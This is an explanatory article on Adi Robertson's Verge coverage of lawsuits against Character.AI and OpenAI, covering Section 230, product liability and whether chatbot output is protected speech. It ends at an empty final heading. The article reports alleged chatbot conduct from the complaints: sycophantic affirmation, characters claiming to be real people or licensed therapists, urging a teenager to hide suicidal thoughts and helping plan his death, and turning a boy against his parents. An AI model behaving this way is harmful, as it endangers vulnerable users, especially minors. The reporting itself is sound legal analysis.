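# Adi Robertson's reporting on chatbot harm lawsuits and child-safety AI laws

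## Who is Adi Robertson, and what has she written about chatbot harm?

Adi Robertson is senior editor for tech and policy at The Verge, a US technology news site. In December 2024 she began reporting on Character.AI, a chatbot service popular with teenagers, after families sued its makers, blaming the service for a 14-year-old's suicide and another teenager's self-harm. She wrote at least four articles on the subject: one on the second lawsuit, two on safety features the company added, and one on an early court ruling about whether a chatbot's output counts as speech.

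She wrote the first three before the judge in the first case had made any important rulings. After the fourth, Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle suits brought by families (Fortune, 2026), and plaintiffs also began suing over ChatGPT. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general announced suits against its maker, OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) covers these alongside five new private complaints from the same period.

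Robertson has worked at The Verge since 2011. Her author page lists copyright law, online free expression, virtual reality, the history of computing and do-it-yourself biohacking among her subjects. A shorter biography from Silicon Flatirons, a technology policy centre at the University of Colorado, gives her earlier title of senior reporter, adds content moderation and games to her subjects, and lists three web games she designed. She therefore came to the chatbot lawsuits after covering the law of online platforms, and this background shows in her attention to who is responsible for a piece of text and whether laws written for websites apply to chatbots that generate their own.

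### Her articles, and her colleagues'

Her four articles on Character.AI, in order:

- 10 December 2024: Robertson (2024), in *Character.AI sued again over ‘harmful’ messages sent to teens*, reports a Texas suit on behalf of a 17-year-old who says the service led him to harm himself.
- 12 December 2024: *Character.AI has retrained its chatbots to stop chatting up teens* covers the company's announcement of a separate model for users under 18, with new warnings and a promise of parental controls.
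- March 2025: *Character.ai can now tell parents which bots their kid is talking to* describes Parental Insights, a weekly report on a teenager's use of the service.
- 21 May 2025: *Are Character AI’s chatbots protected speech?* explains why a Florida judge refused to throw out the first suit on free-speech grounds.

Her later posts touch on the subject more briefly. In a short item in 2026, she described a German ruling that Google is responsible for false statements in its AI search summaries. The court reasoned, as quoted by The Verge, that the summaries are "independent, new, and substantive statements" rather than pointers to other people's websites. The American chatbot suits depend on a similar distinction, though German law does not bind American judges. In May 2026 she covered the trial in Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's case against OpenAI and its chief executive, where the computer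 scientist Stuart Russell listed reinforcing a user's "delusional beliefs" among AI's risks. Robertson reported the remark in passing and observed that little of the testimony so far was about OpenAI in particular.

Other reporters wrote much of The Verge's coverage of these events. Emma Roth covered the first lawsuit in October 2024, in *Character.AI and Google sued after chatbot-obsessed teen’s death* (Roth, 2024), which set out the claims of Megan Garcia, whose son Sewell Setzer III had died that February. She later covered a suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and then himself, in *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT put a ‘target’ on murdered woman*. Richard Lawler reported OpenAI's response to the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who took his own life, in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*.

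Robertson's colleagues also wrote the stories on regulation. Lauren Feiner covered the inquiry into companion chatbots by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. The agency used 6(b) orders, which are demands for information for its studies and are not themselves enforcement actions. Roth covered SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, while it was still a bill, and Hayden Field covered its signing. Robertson's title places her on the policy desk, but the bylines don't show whether she edited these stories, and credit for the reporting goes to the writers they name.

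### What Character.AI is

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two former Google engineers, founded Character.AI in 2021 and raised nearly $200 million from investors, according to Ars Technica's *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* (2025). The service runs on a large language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce plausible replies. Users customise the model into characters with their own names and manners, which they can keep private or share with other users. Some characters imitate figures from television, films and games. Setzer talked to one modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Other characters had names like "Therapist" and "Are You Feeling Lonely", as Roth noted.

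The company that trained the model and the person chatting with it both shape every reply, and often so does another user who designed the character. A court deciding whose words these are has no obvious precedent to follow. Roth wrote in the first Verge story on the litigation that questions of liability had no clear answers because the output depends on the user's input.

ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot that its maker offers for many tasks, not mainly for role-play or company. A companion chatbot is an AI system built to hold continuing, human-like conversations that serve a user's social or emotional needs. Character.AI is mostly a companion service, though its users have also made chatbots for other purposes, such as life coaching. Robertson called Character.AI a "chatbot service" in her first three articles and a "companion chatbot service" in May 2025. By then, several state lawmakers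 were proposing rules for what they called companion chatbots.

In her December 2024 article on the Texas suit, Robertson listed three ways Character.AI differed from ChatGPT. It centred on fictional role-play, let bots make sexualised comments, though usually not very explicit ones, and accepted anyone who claimed to be 13 or over without asking for a parent's consent. ChatGPT required that consent for older minors at the time.

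Critics of companion chatbots worry most about the relationship itself. Torney (2025), in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, argued that these products exploit teenagers' need for validation by offering unlimited praise without the friction of real friendships. Torney is an advocate, and the testimony explains how these products could cause harm but doesn't measure it. People also have intimate conversations with general-purpose chatbots. Lawler reported that Raine had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months.

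### The ties to Google

The families sued Google as well as Character.AI because of the founders' history with Google, which has never owned Character.AI. Garcia's lawyers say that Shazeer and De Freitas built a language model called Meena at Google and left after the company decided not to launch it. Roth reported that the lawyers quote Shazeer as saying large companies face too much "brand risk" to launch "anything fun". In August 2024 Google paid to license Character.AI's technology and hired the founders back. Siegler (2026), in *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room*, puts the price at $2.7 billion, and Ars Technica puts it at about $3 billion.

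Google told Robertson in a statement that it and Character.AI are "completely separate, unrelated" companies and that it never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's model. Setzer died six months before the licensing deal, so a case against Google over his death has to rest largely on what happened earlier, when the founders still worked at Google or were setting up on their own. Robertson wrote of "indirect connections" to Google in December 2024, but by May 2025, when the judge had kept Google in the case, she described it as "closely tied" to Character.AI.

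Character.AI stopped open-ended chat for users under 18 on 25 November 2025, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. It has been in Chapter 11 bankruptcy since 12 October 2026. This US procedure lets a company keep running while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. The company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), but did not say how much each contributed.

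Smirks and Pangs Acquisition then won Character.ai's consumer platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million. Disney won a non-exclusive licence to some of the intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. Under the terms in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the platform's buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18. The sales still need the court's approval, and a hearing is set for 7 and 8 December 2026.

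### The legal terms

Garcia brought a wrongful-death suit, a civil claim by a dead person's family that the defendant's fault caused the death. The teenager at the centre of the Texas suit, J.F., is alive, so that suit is not a wrongful-death claim. Both suits rely on defective design, the product-liability claim that a product was unsafe because of how it was designed. The plaintiffs chose this claim to avoid the defence that a bot's words are not products. They can object instead to how the service was built, for example that it did not check ages or notice users at risk of suicide.

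Section 230, part of a 1996 US law, is one of two legal obstacles the families face. It protects online services from most liability for content supplied by others, so people who sue a social network over a stranger's post usually lose. The families argue that a company is liable for its chatbot's text because the text comes from the company's own model. User-made characters complicate that argument because someone outside the company helped create them.

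The other defence, based on the First Amendment, is that chatbot output is constitutionally protected speech, so liability for it is barred or limited. In Garcia's case, the defendants also argued that a win for her would violate users' right to receive the chatbot's content, according to TLPC, a University of Colorado law clinic that filed a brief on Garcia's side.

Defendants usually raise such arguments first in a motion to dismiss, which is a request to end a case early. The judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether the law would offer a remedy. If the motion fails, the case continues, but nobody has yet proved what the chatbot did or what it caused.

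Some statutes include a private right of action, which lets injured people sue under the law themselves, while others leave enforcement to officials. Any rule that treats minors differently needs some form of age assurance, which means any method of estimating or verifying a user's age, from asking for a birthday to checking an identity document.

### How she reports

Robertson works from documents. In her article on the Texas suit, nearly everything about J.F. comes from the complaint and its screenshots, and she attributes it sentence by sentence. She writes in her own voice about things a reader could check, such as the site's age limit. She also points out that although each case concerns individual children, the lawyers are making a broader argument about how the company designed the service and trained its model.

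Robertson wrote in December 2024 that the defective-design approach is "popular — though far from ironclad". No court has yet accepted the theory that a chatbot's maker is responsible for whatever the bot produces, which she said "remains mostly untested". She said the same of the claim that the service itself had sexually abused minors through role-play. Her article reports what the family alleged and makes clear that the law might not support them.

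Robertson looks at the product herself when she can. For her piece on the model for teenagers, she visited the site, found a new disclaimer on every bot, and opened one named "Therapist" whose tagline claimed a professional licence. A yellow warning box now contradicted the tagline, and The Verge published a picture of the two together. Her visit confirmed the labels but could not show whether the new model behaved better with teenagers. Her only source for that was the company's press release, which she quoted and identified as such. She also pointed out that Parental Insights is optional, that the teenager sets it up, and that parents do not see the chats. Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025) dates the launch to 25 March.

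Of the four articles, only the one from May 2025 quotes an outside expert, Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group. Branum found the judge's First Amendment analysis "pretty thin" but acknowledged that the questions were new and hard. She works on free expression, and the article doesn't quote a product-liability scholar on the other half of the case. The other three articles rely on filings, company statements and Robertson's own knowledge of platform law. That is normal for same-day news, but it means readers get Robertson's judgment of a legal theory more often than a specialist's.

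Robertson's same-day article on the Texas suit has two slips, neither of which affects the legal analysis. She wrote only of J.F. and his family, but Tech Justice Law's *A.F., on behalf of J.F. v. Character Technologies*, a page by one of the groups that brought the case, lists two minors as plaintiffs. She also called Google the cofounders' "former workplace", although both had gone back there that summer. Two days later she correctly described them as "ex-Googlers who have since returned to Google".

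She offers few opinions and keeps them short. Her clearest prediction in the four articles comes at the end of her March 2025 piece on Parental Insights. She wrote that with enthusiasm for AI regulation and child-safety laws "booming", the company would probably have to take further steps.

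## How does she explain the lawsuits, and how have they fared?

Robertson presented the first suits as an argument about how Character.AI built its service. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with the families in January 2026, so no jury considered that argument. Lawyers have since made the same argument against OpenAI, which faced 33 coordinated suits in a San Francisco court by December 2026.

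### What the first families alleged

Megan Garcia sued in October 2024. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, by her lawyers at Tech Justice Law, calls the case the first wrongful-death suit against an AI chatbot company. The lawyers say Sewell Setzer III's mental health declined soon after he downloaded the app, and that he lost sleep, struggled at school and withdrew from other people. Characters sent him romantic messages, and one urged him to stay "loyal" to it. When he expressed suicidal thoughts, the lawyers say, no meaningful safeguard took effect and the bot kept returning to the subject.

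The Texas suit followed in December. J.F. began using the service at 15, and his family says he became "intensely angry and unstable", developed severe anxiety and depression for the first time, and began to harm himself. In the conversations the family blames, Robertson reported, one bot playing a fictional character talked about its past self-harm, and others blamed J.F.'s parents and discouraged him from asking them for help. During a conversation about limits on screen time, another bot wrote that it was "not surprised" when children killed their parents over "abuse".

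The second child in the case was 9 when she first used Character.AI, and her family says it exposed her to sexual content. Michigan Public's *Lawsuit*, a report by the US broadcaster NPR, covers both children. It also explains that Character.AI users can rewrite a bot's replies, which weakens this kind of evidence. The site marks such replies as "edited", and the families' lawyers told NPR that nobody had edited the replies in the complaint.

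### The legal argument, step by step

The families start from ordinary product law. Under strict liability, an injured person must prove that the design was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. Garcia pleaded strict liability for the design and for a failure to warn. She also pleaded negligence, which requires proof of carelessness.

The plaintiffs then have to identify the defect. Robertson picked out three accusations: that Character.AI knowingly designed the site to encourage compulsive use, that it left out guardrails that could flag users at risk of suicide, and that it trained its model to deliver sexualised and violent content. All three concern decisions the company made before J.F. or Setzer typed anything. The messages in the screenshots are evidence of a bad design, much as a crash can be evidence of bad brakes. The Texas lawyers insisted that the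 messages were not "hallucinations", the usual term for a model making things up, because a random error is harder to blame on a design choice.

The next issue is Section 230, which bars treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". The families can answer, as people suing social networks do, that they are suing over design, not publishing. They can also argue that the chatbot's text is the company's own, an argument social media plaintiffs usually lack. Robertson concentrated on this second argument and called it "mostly untested". But the more firmly the families insist that the words belong to the company, the more easily the company can claim them as its own protected speech.

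Robertson called the design theory "far from ironclad", a reasonable doubt in December 2024, when no judge had ruled on it in a chatbot case. But her summary of the theory loosely merged two kinds of claim when she wrote that the plaintiffs accuse a site of violating "consumer protection laws through defective design". Garcia pleaded defective design under product-liability law and, separately, a breach of Florida's statute on deceptive and unfair trade practices. Product-liability law covers injuries caused by dangerous products, while consumer-protection law mostly covers whether a company misled people or treated them unfairly, and state officials can enforce it themselves. The difference hardly mattered in a same-day news story, but private plaintiffs and state governments have since brought these two kinds of claim against OpenAI.

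Her article also does not cover whether a chatbot is a product, which has become a central question in the OpenAI cases. OpenAI argues in its court filings that ChatGPT is a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). If the judge agrees, the families would lose their strict-liability claims. They could still sue for negligence, but would have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

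### From Character.AI to ChatGPT

Robertson called Character.AI a "particularly obvious legal target" because of its connections to Google, its popularity with teenagers and its relatively permissive design, which she contrasted with ChatGPT's. Less than nine months later, in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco.

The Raines blame deliberate choices in the design of GPT-4o, the model their son was using. As Lawler reported in The Verge, they allege that ChatGPT urged him to hide his suicidal thoughts from his family and helped him plan his death when it should have stopped the conversation. ChatGPT has no cast of romantic characters, so the lawyers suing OpenAI had to find the defect in more ordinary features. Lawyers for seven other plaintiffs listed them in a November 2025 petition, attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026):

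- a lasting memory that stores intimate details about the user
- human-like mannerisms that convey empathy
- sycophancy, meaning a tendency to mirror and affirm whatever the user feels
- a habit of prolonging the conversation
- availability at any hour, so that it can take the place of other people.

The case against OpenAI is harder to make than the one against Character.AI. Under California law, a plaintiff can prove a design defect by showing that the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. Many adults want an assistant with memory and a warm manner, and OpenAI can tell a jury so, whereas few people would defend sexual role-play with a 14-year-old as a benefit.

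Two of Robertson's three reasons also apply to OpenAI. The petition cites a Pew survey in which the share of teenagers using ChatGPT for schoolwork doubled between 2023 and 2024. OpenAI is also a large company, and MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) lists Microsoft, which is larger, as a defendant too. The plaintiffs sued without the third reason, a permissive design, and not all the victims were teenagers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, quotes the petition's breakdown of its eight cases. Five involve a death, and three of those who died were adults, aged 23, 26 and 48. Robertson correctly explained why lawyers began with Character.AI. She never wrote that ChatGPT was safe from such suits, but her contrast between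 the two could have given readers that impression.

OpenAI denies liability in the Raines' lawsuit. Lawler reported that the company attributes the death to Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT and points to its terms of use, which required a parent's consent for minors and prohibited using the service for self-harm. Robertson had mentioned the consent rule as a sign that ChatGPT was stricter than Character.AI.

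Misuse can defeat a product claim when the maker could not have foreseen it. OpenAI will find it difficult to argue that the misuse here was unforeseeable. It wrote a rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm and built in referrals to crisis services, so it plainly expected some users to raise the subject. A consent rule also protects few children if the company doesn't check ages.

### Proving that a chatbot caused harm

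OpenAI also says that ChatGPT did not cause Adam Raine's death, and that his full chat history shows this. According to the company, the chatbot refused many of his questions about self-harm and directed him to loved ones, crisis lines and other help more than 100 times. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, quotes this account.

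The more than 100 referrals suggest that the safeguards often worked, which would count against a claim that OpenAI had none. They also suggest that the system detected signs of danger that many times and the conversations continued anyway, which is close to the Raines' complaint. OpenAI gave the court more of the chats under seal, so the public cannot check how the referrals relate to the harmful replies.

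In January 2024, before any of these suits were filed, Robertson covered a Senate hearing on child safety at which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified that research had not shown social media to cause worse mental health in young people. She wrote that this "isn't necessarily wrong, partly because causal links are very hard to prove", and that the research suggested a variety of possible effects. She has not applied this point to chatbots in her four articles on Character.AI.

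Some of the difficulty still applies. Researchers usually study large groups of teenagers, while a civil court has to decide whether a product more likely than not contributed to one person's harm. Chat logs help by recording exactly what the user saw, but they can't establish what would have happened without the chatbot. A teenager may turn to a chatbot because he is already unhappy, so finding heavy use and a decline together doesn't establish which caused the other.

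The families' lawyers therefore stress timing and the absence of other explanations. In one of the newest cases, Charbel Habib of Lebanon is suing OpenAI over the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias, in April 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says Mathias had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. The family says philosophical conversations that ChatGPT led him into convinced him life was suffering. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*) that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. If true, these facts make a stronger case on causation than most, but so far they come only from the family's side. Plaintiffs who were ill before they used ChatGPT will have to argue that it made them worse.

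The plaintiffs also face a legal obstacle, because courts have often treated suicide as a person's independent act, which breaks the causal chain between a defendant's fault and the death, although there are exceptions. The causal link is even less direct when a user harms someone else. A widow is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which she says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman intended and had no duty to warn anyone.

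### Who is responsible for the text?

OpenAI has also invoked Section 230 against the Raines, according to Lawler. ChatGPT is a clearer test of that defence than Character.AI, because no other user wrote a character for Adam Raine to talk to. OpenAI would have to argue that the information came from others because it drew on his prompts or the model's training text. That is difficult because the statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so OpenAI may lose the protection even if it was only partly responsible.

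Robertson returned to the question of authorship in June 2026, in a short post on The Verge about the German ruling against Google. The case began when Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, wrongly linked a publishing house to subscription scams. The Munich regional court granted the publisher an interim injunction and held Google directly liable (Vetrugno, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, 2026). It also rejected Google's argument that users should check the answers themselves (The Decoder, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). One of the court's reasons, according to the account Robertson quoted, was that only Google could compare its summaries with the websites behind them.

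Vetrugno dates the decision to 28 May. Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, dates it to Friday 12 June, but The Decoder published Google's response on 11 June, so the May date is more likely. Google plans to appeal and says the case concerns a few narrow errors, according to Shopifreaks' *Google will appeal a German court ruling that finds it legally liable* (2026), which relies on a Reuters report. Robertson was careful to call the ruling an "early decision".

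The reasoning would help the American families. Google's summaries draw on other people's websites much more directly than ChatGPT's replies do, and the judges still treated them as Google's own statements. But the judges were not applying Section 230. The injury was also simpler, because a false statement about a business damages it once people read it. The publisher did not have to prove that the summary had led anyone to hurt themselves.

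In the United States, the closest rulings come from social media cases. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that in November 2025 a California judge again refused to accept Section 230 as a complete defence to claims that platforms had harmed young users, and sent three cases to trial. A Los Angeles jury later found against Meta and Google over harm to a young woman's mental health. Meta has asked the judge to throw out that verdict, arguing that she was addicted to content other people had posted and not to the platforms (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). A chatbot company would struggle to make that argument about text its own model wrote.

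In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability and does not give companies immunity from being sued. In *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, a post on the technology site Techdirt, Masnick (2026) attacks the decision, arguing that the law was valuable mainly because it ended weak cases early and cheaply. The ruling binds federal judges in California. State judges there, who are handling most of the ChatGPT cases, may follow it but do not have to.

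As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's own output in a case about injury or death. Tech Justice Law's summary of the May 2025 ruling in Garcia's case covers free speech and Google's role but lists no holding on Section 230. Robertson's phrase "mostly untested" still describes this part of the argument two years later.

### Where the cases stand

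The suits against Character.AI ended without a ruling on liability. Garcia's case had already survived a motion to dismiss when families filed three more in federal courts in September 2025, which Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025) covered. On 7 January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle suits over injuries to underage users, including the suicides of two teenagers, according to Law360's *E.S. et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. Garcia's suit was one of them. A settlement shows that the defendants preferred paying to going to trial, but it does not establish that the design was defective or caused a death, and it sets no precedent.

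Kentucky sued Character.AI's parent company in early 2026, alleging unfair and deceptive practices, as the psychiatrist Pierre mentions in an interview (Frances and Pierre, 2026). The company's bankruptcy in October makes further private suits less attractive, because Chapter 11 normally pauses them and leaves plaintiffs competing with other creditors.

Most of the litigation activity has shifted to cases against OpenAI. *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025) lists seven new product-liability suits filed that month. Batt and Dinçer both work for one of the groups that filed them. On 3 February 2026 a judge ordered twelve California cases, including Raine, to proceed together so that one judge can manage the evidence and the shared legal questions. OpenAI supported this, and Adam's father, Matthew Raine, opposed it. The order also paused arguments over whether the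 complaints were legally sound until a coordinating judge took over.

Six months later, that judge, Ethan Schulman, was still organising the plaintiffs' side. In August he approved four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee. By 1 December the group of lawsuits had grown to 33, and Raine, the oldest death case against OpenAI, apparently had no verdict or trial date.

A related case, over the man who killed his mother and then himself, is proceeding separately in federal court. OpenAI asked the judge to set it aside because a similar case was pending in state court. The judge refused in April 2026, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He decided only which court should hear the claims and did not address whether they were sound.

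The states are relying on consumer-protection law. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight attorneys general followed in October, each in their own state's courts. Those eight share the same lawyers and use long identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling parents and the public its products were safe when they were not. The states also accuse it of using sycophancy and imitated emotion to keep people talking, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. These suits depend less on proving what caused a particular death, such as Adam Raine's, because a state can win by showing that OpenAI's safety claims were misleading.

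## Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

No American court has settled this question for chatbots. Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, came closest in an order filed on 21 May 2025, when she refused to throw out Megan Garcia's suit on First Amendment grounds. Robertson explained the decision the same day in *Are Character AI’s chatbots protected speech?*, and accurately added in the headline that "one court isn't sure". Other coverage went further than the judge. TechSpot, for example, reported in *Judge rules AI chatbot in teen suicide case is not protected* that the chatbots do not qualify for First Amendment protection.

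### What Conway decided about speech

The companies argued that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims, because a chatbot's replies are speech that its users have a right to receive. In the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), Conway first ruled that a company may rely on its users' rights, although people in court can normally assert only their own. She compared Character.AI to a beer seller in Oklahoma, which let young women buy weak beer but not young men. The Supreme Court had allowed the seller to defend the young men's rights. Robertson left out Conway's ruling on this point, which favored the company and which later defendants can cite. Conway added in a footnote that the chatbot itself is not a person and has no constitutional rights.

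The companies still had to show that the output was speech. They compared a conversation on Character.AI to talking with a non-player character in a video game or with other people on a social network. The Supreme Court has extended First Amendment protection to video games (in 2011) and to social networks' choices about which posts to carry (in 2024). Conway replied that the resemblance was not enough. The Supreme Court protected games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot, music and the player's interaction with a virtual world. The companies had not explained how a chatbot does the same or, in her words, "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech".

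Garcia's lawyers wanted a stricter test, under which output counts as speech only if someone intended to express something by it. Conway agreed with the companies that this test applies to conduct, such as burning a flag, not words. But she reasoned that courts use the test to identify conduct that resembles speech, so speech itself must also be expressive.

To judge whether chatbot output is expressive, Conway turned to Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in the 2024 case. Barrett compared two ways of moderating a social network. In the first, an algorithm carries out the owner's decision to remove posts supporting a particular position. In the second, the owner tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leaves it to determine which posts qualify. Barrett asked whether any human had made an expressive choice in the second example. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked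 more like that example "at this stage of the litigation", and said she was "not prepared" to hold that it was speech.

Conway declined to decide the question early. The companies lost their motion to dismiss on this point but kept the defence, and they could have raised it again once the evidence showed how the company had trained the model and which choices its staff had made. TLPC, the Colorado law clinic, had urged her in March 2025 not to rule without those facts. *The Listener's First Amendment*, a law review article, also ties the refusal to the stage of the case. Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project count the rejection of the speech argument among the order's "important holdings", which is true of the motion but too strong for the wider question. Still, Conway's use of Barrett's second example suggests that she was leaning against protection.

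### Words and design

Robertson wrote that the outcome would depend largely on whether Character.AI is legally a defective "product". Florida applies strict liability only to products, and the standard legal examples are objects such as cars, water heaters and chairs. Courts rarely treat ideas or words as products.

Robertson singles out a 2002 ruling, cited in the order, about the fighting game *Mortal Kombat*. A mother had sued the game's maker, alleging that it inspired a player to stab her son. The court found that the alleged harm came from the ideas the game expressed, and that those ideas were not a product. Garcia also blames allegedly addictive entertainment for a child's death, so her strict-liability claims fail if Character.AI is like *Mortal Kombat*.

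Conway got around the precedent by drawing on a Florida case about the ride-hailing company Lyft. A person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the company's app had distracted the driver, and the trial court treated the app as a product because the complaint was about how the app worked, not about any idea it conveyed. Conway likewise separated Garcia's allegations about content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, from those about design. The design allegations were that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no reporting mechanism, gave users no way to exclude indecent content and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. She ruled that Character.AI is a product "so far as" the claims arise from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects.

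A company can check a user's age without changing what its chatbot writes, so the allegation about age checks is clearly about design. The human mannerisms are harder to classify. Garcia's complaint describes characters that stutter, write "Uhm" and insist they are real people. The company may have designed them to behave that way, but the user experiences the design as words, so another judge could reasonably treat it as expression.

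Robertson reported the complaints about age checks and indecent content, but not that Conway had accepted the product argument to this extent. Robertson's readers could have thought the speech and product questions were equally open. Conway was firmer on the product question, although her ruling does not bind the California judge who must decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

Robertson also wrote that Character.AI's text is not "authored as directly" as most video-game dialogue, because the system generates it largely by "reacting to and mirroring user inputs". Conway had wanted this kind of detailed comparison from the companies, but it mostly weakens their case. If no writer chose the words, it is harder to find a person's expression in them, and the *Mortal Kombat* precedent concerns material that people did create. But if a reply mirrors what the user typed, some of the expression in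 it may be the user's own. In August 2026 a California judge considering social media feeds treated mirroring as a reason against protection, calling personalised feeds a "mirror" of users' interests (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*).

### Which claims survived

Conway dismissed one of Garcia's claims and let the rest continue, including the wrongful-death claim and the strict-liability claim over the app's design. Her reasons on the others were:

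- **Negligence:** The defendants had no custody of Setzer, which is the usual basis for a duty to prevent a suicide. But by releasing the app they had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control.
- **Breach of a Florida law on online sexual conduct with children under 16:** Neither side had properly argued whether the chats amounted to simulated sexual activity, so the claim stayed in.
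- **Failure to warn:** Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers. She did not also have to show that she usually heeded warnings.
- **Deceptive and unfair trade practices:** Many characters claimed to be real people, and Garcia alleged that her son believed them.
- **Unjust enrichment:** The defendants had allegedly profited unfairly from Setzer's subscription fees and personal data.

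The judge dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact for this claim, and Setzer's only contact with the characters was through a screen. The conduct was also directed at him, not his mother, who was not present. Robertson did not mention the dismissal.

Robertson describes the trade-practices claim accurately but misses a weakness. She quoted the allegation that some characters posed as licensed mental health professionals. Conway noted that Garcia had never specifically alleged that her son believed this, so the claim survived on the allegation that he thought the characters were real.

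Robertson wrote that Google stayed in the case because of its links with the company and the product. Conway relied on two legal theories. The first was that Google could be liable as the maker of a component, because Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google and that Character.AI could not have run without Google's computing services. The second was aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing. As evidence of that knowledge, Conway cited allegations that Google's researchers had identified the dangers of the earlier model. She let the founders renew their objection to being sued in Florida after 90 days, and dropped Google's parent company, Alphabet, at Garcia's request.

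### The case for protection, and the case against

Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) told Robertson that Conway's speech analysis was "pretty thin". She argued that much chatbot output is expressive and also reflects the "editorial discretion" of the model's designer. CDT soon joined the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), another digital-rights group, in a June 2025 brief supporting an immediate appeal in the case (EFF and CDT, *Brief of Amici Curiae*, 2025).

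EFF's *Chatbot output can reflect human expression* (2025) describes the human choices that shape a chatbot's output. Developers select the training text and write standing instructions for the chatbot. They also tell human raters which answers to reward, and might ask them to favour answers that match the scientific consensus on climate change. Users add their own instructions. The climate example is an easy case because somebody has decided what view the model should express. It is much less clear that anybody at Character.AI decided to express anything when a character told Setzer to stay "loyal".

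Another argument for protection rests on the audience's rights, so it does not require finding a speaker. At a panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Corbin Barthold of the technology trade group NetChoice pointed out that Aristotle has no First Amendment rights, but Americans have a right to read him. FIRE, a free-speech group, warns in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that without protection the government would have "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell people.

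That danger is real, since a government could order chatbots not to criticise it. But the Aristotle example does not answer Conway's question of whether a chatbot's text communicates ideas in the same sense as a person's, because Aristotle was a person with ideas to communicate.

The families' side says a chatbot's output is not protected speech. Matthew Bergman, one of their lawyers, called the technology "purely a process of statistical correlation" in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. He said the chatbot is "on its own" once a company has set some rough parameters. That is in tension with the families' claim that Character.AI deliberately built a service that produces sexualised messages and keeps teenagers hooked.

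TLPC also argued that the output lacks human intent, and compared this to copyright, which does not protect work that no human created. The comparison is weak because copyright determines who can own a text, while the First Amendment also limits the government's power to stop people from reading it. For example, the government cannot ban Aristotle's works even though nobody owns them.

Barthold also said that a company makes an expressive choice when it decides how readily its chatbot agrees with users. This claim could matter more to the suits against OpenAI, because the plaintiffs list sycophancy as a design defect. If judges accept his view, suing over design would not avoid the First Amendment. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, on the same panel, said that some of what developers do is expressive and a lot of it is not. Her position is more convincing, because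 it would let courts protect a chatbot's political views without also protecting a missing age check.

A company could still be held liable if its chatbot's output were protected speech, just as newspapers still lose libel cases over their articles. EFF accepts that governments can regulate chatbots if the rules are tailored to the harm. Robertson wrote that protection would "likely dramatically lower" a liability suit's chances.

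### After the order

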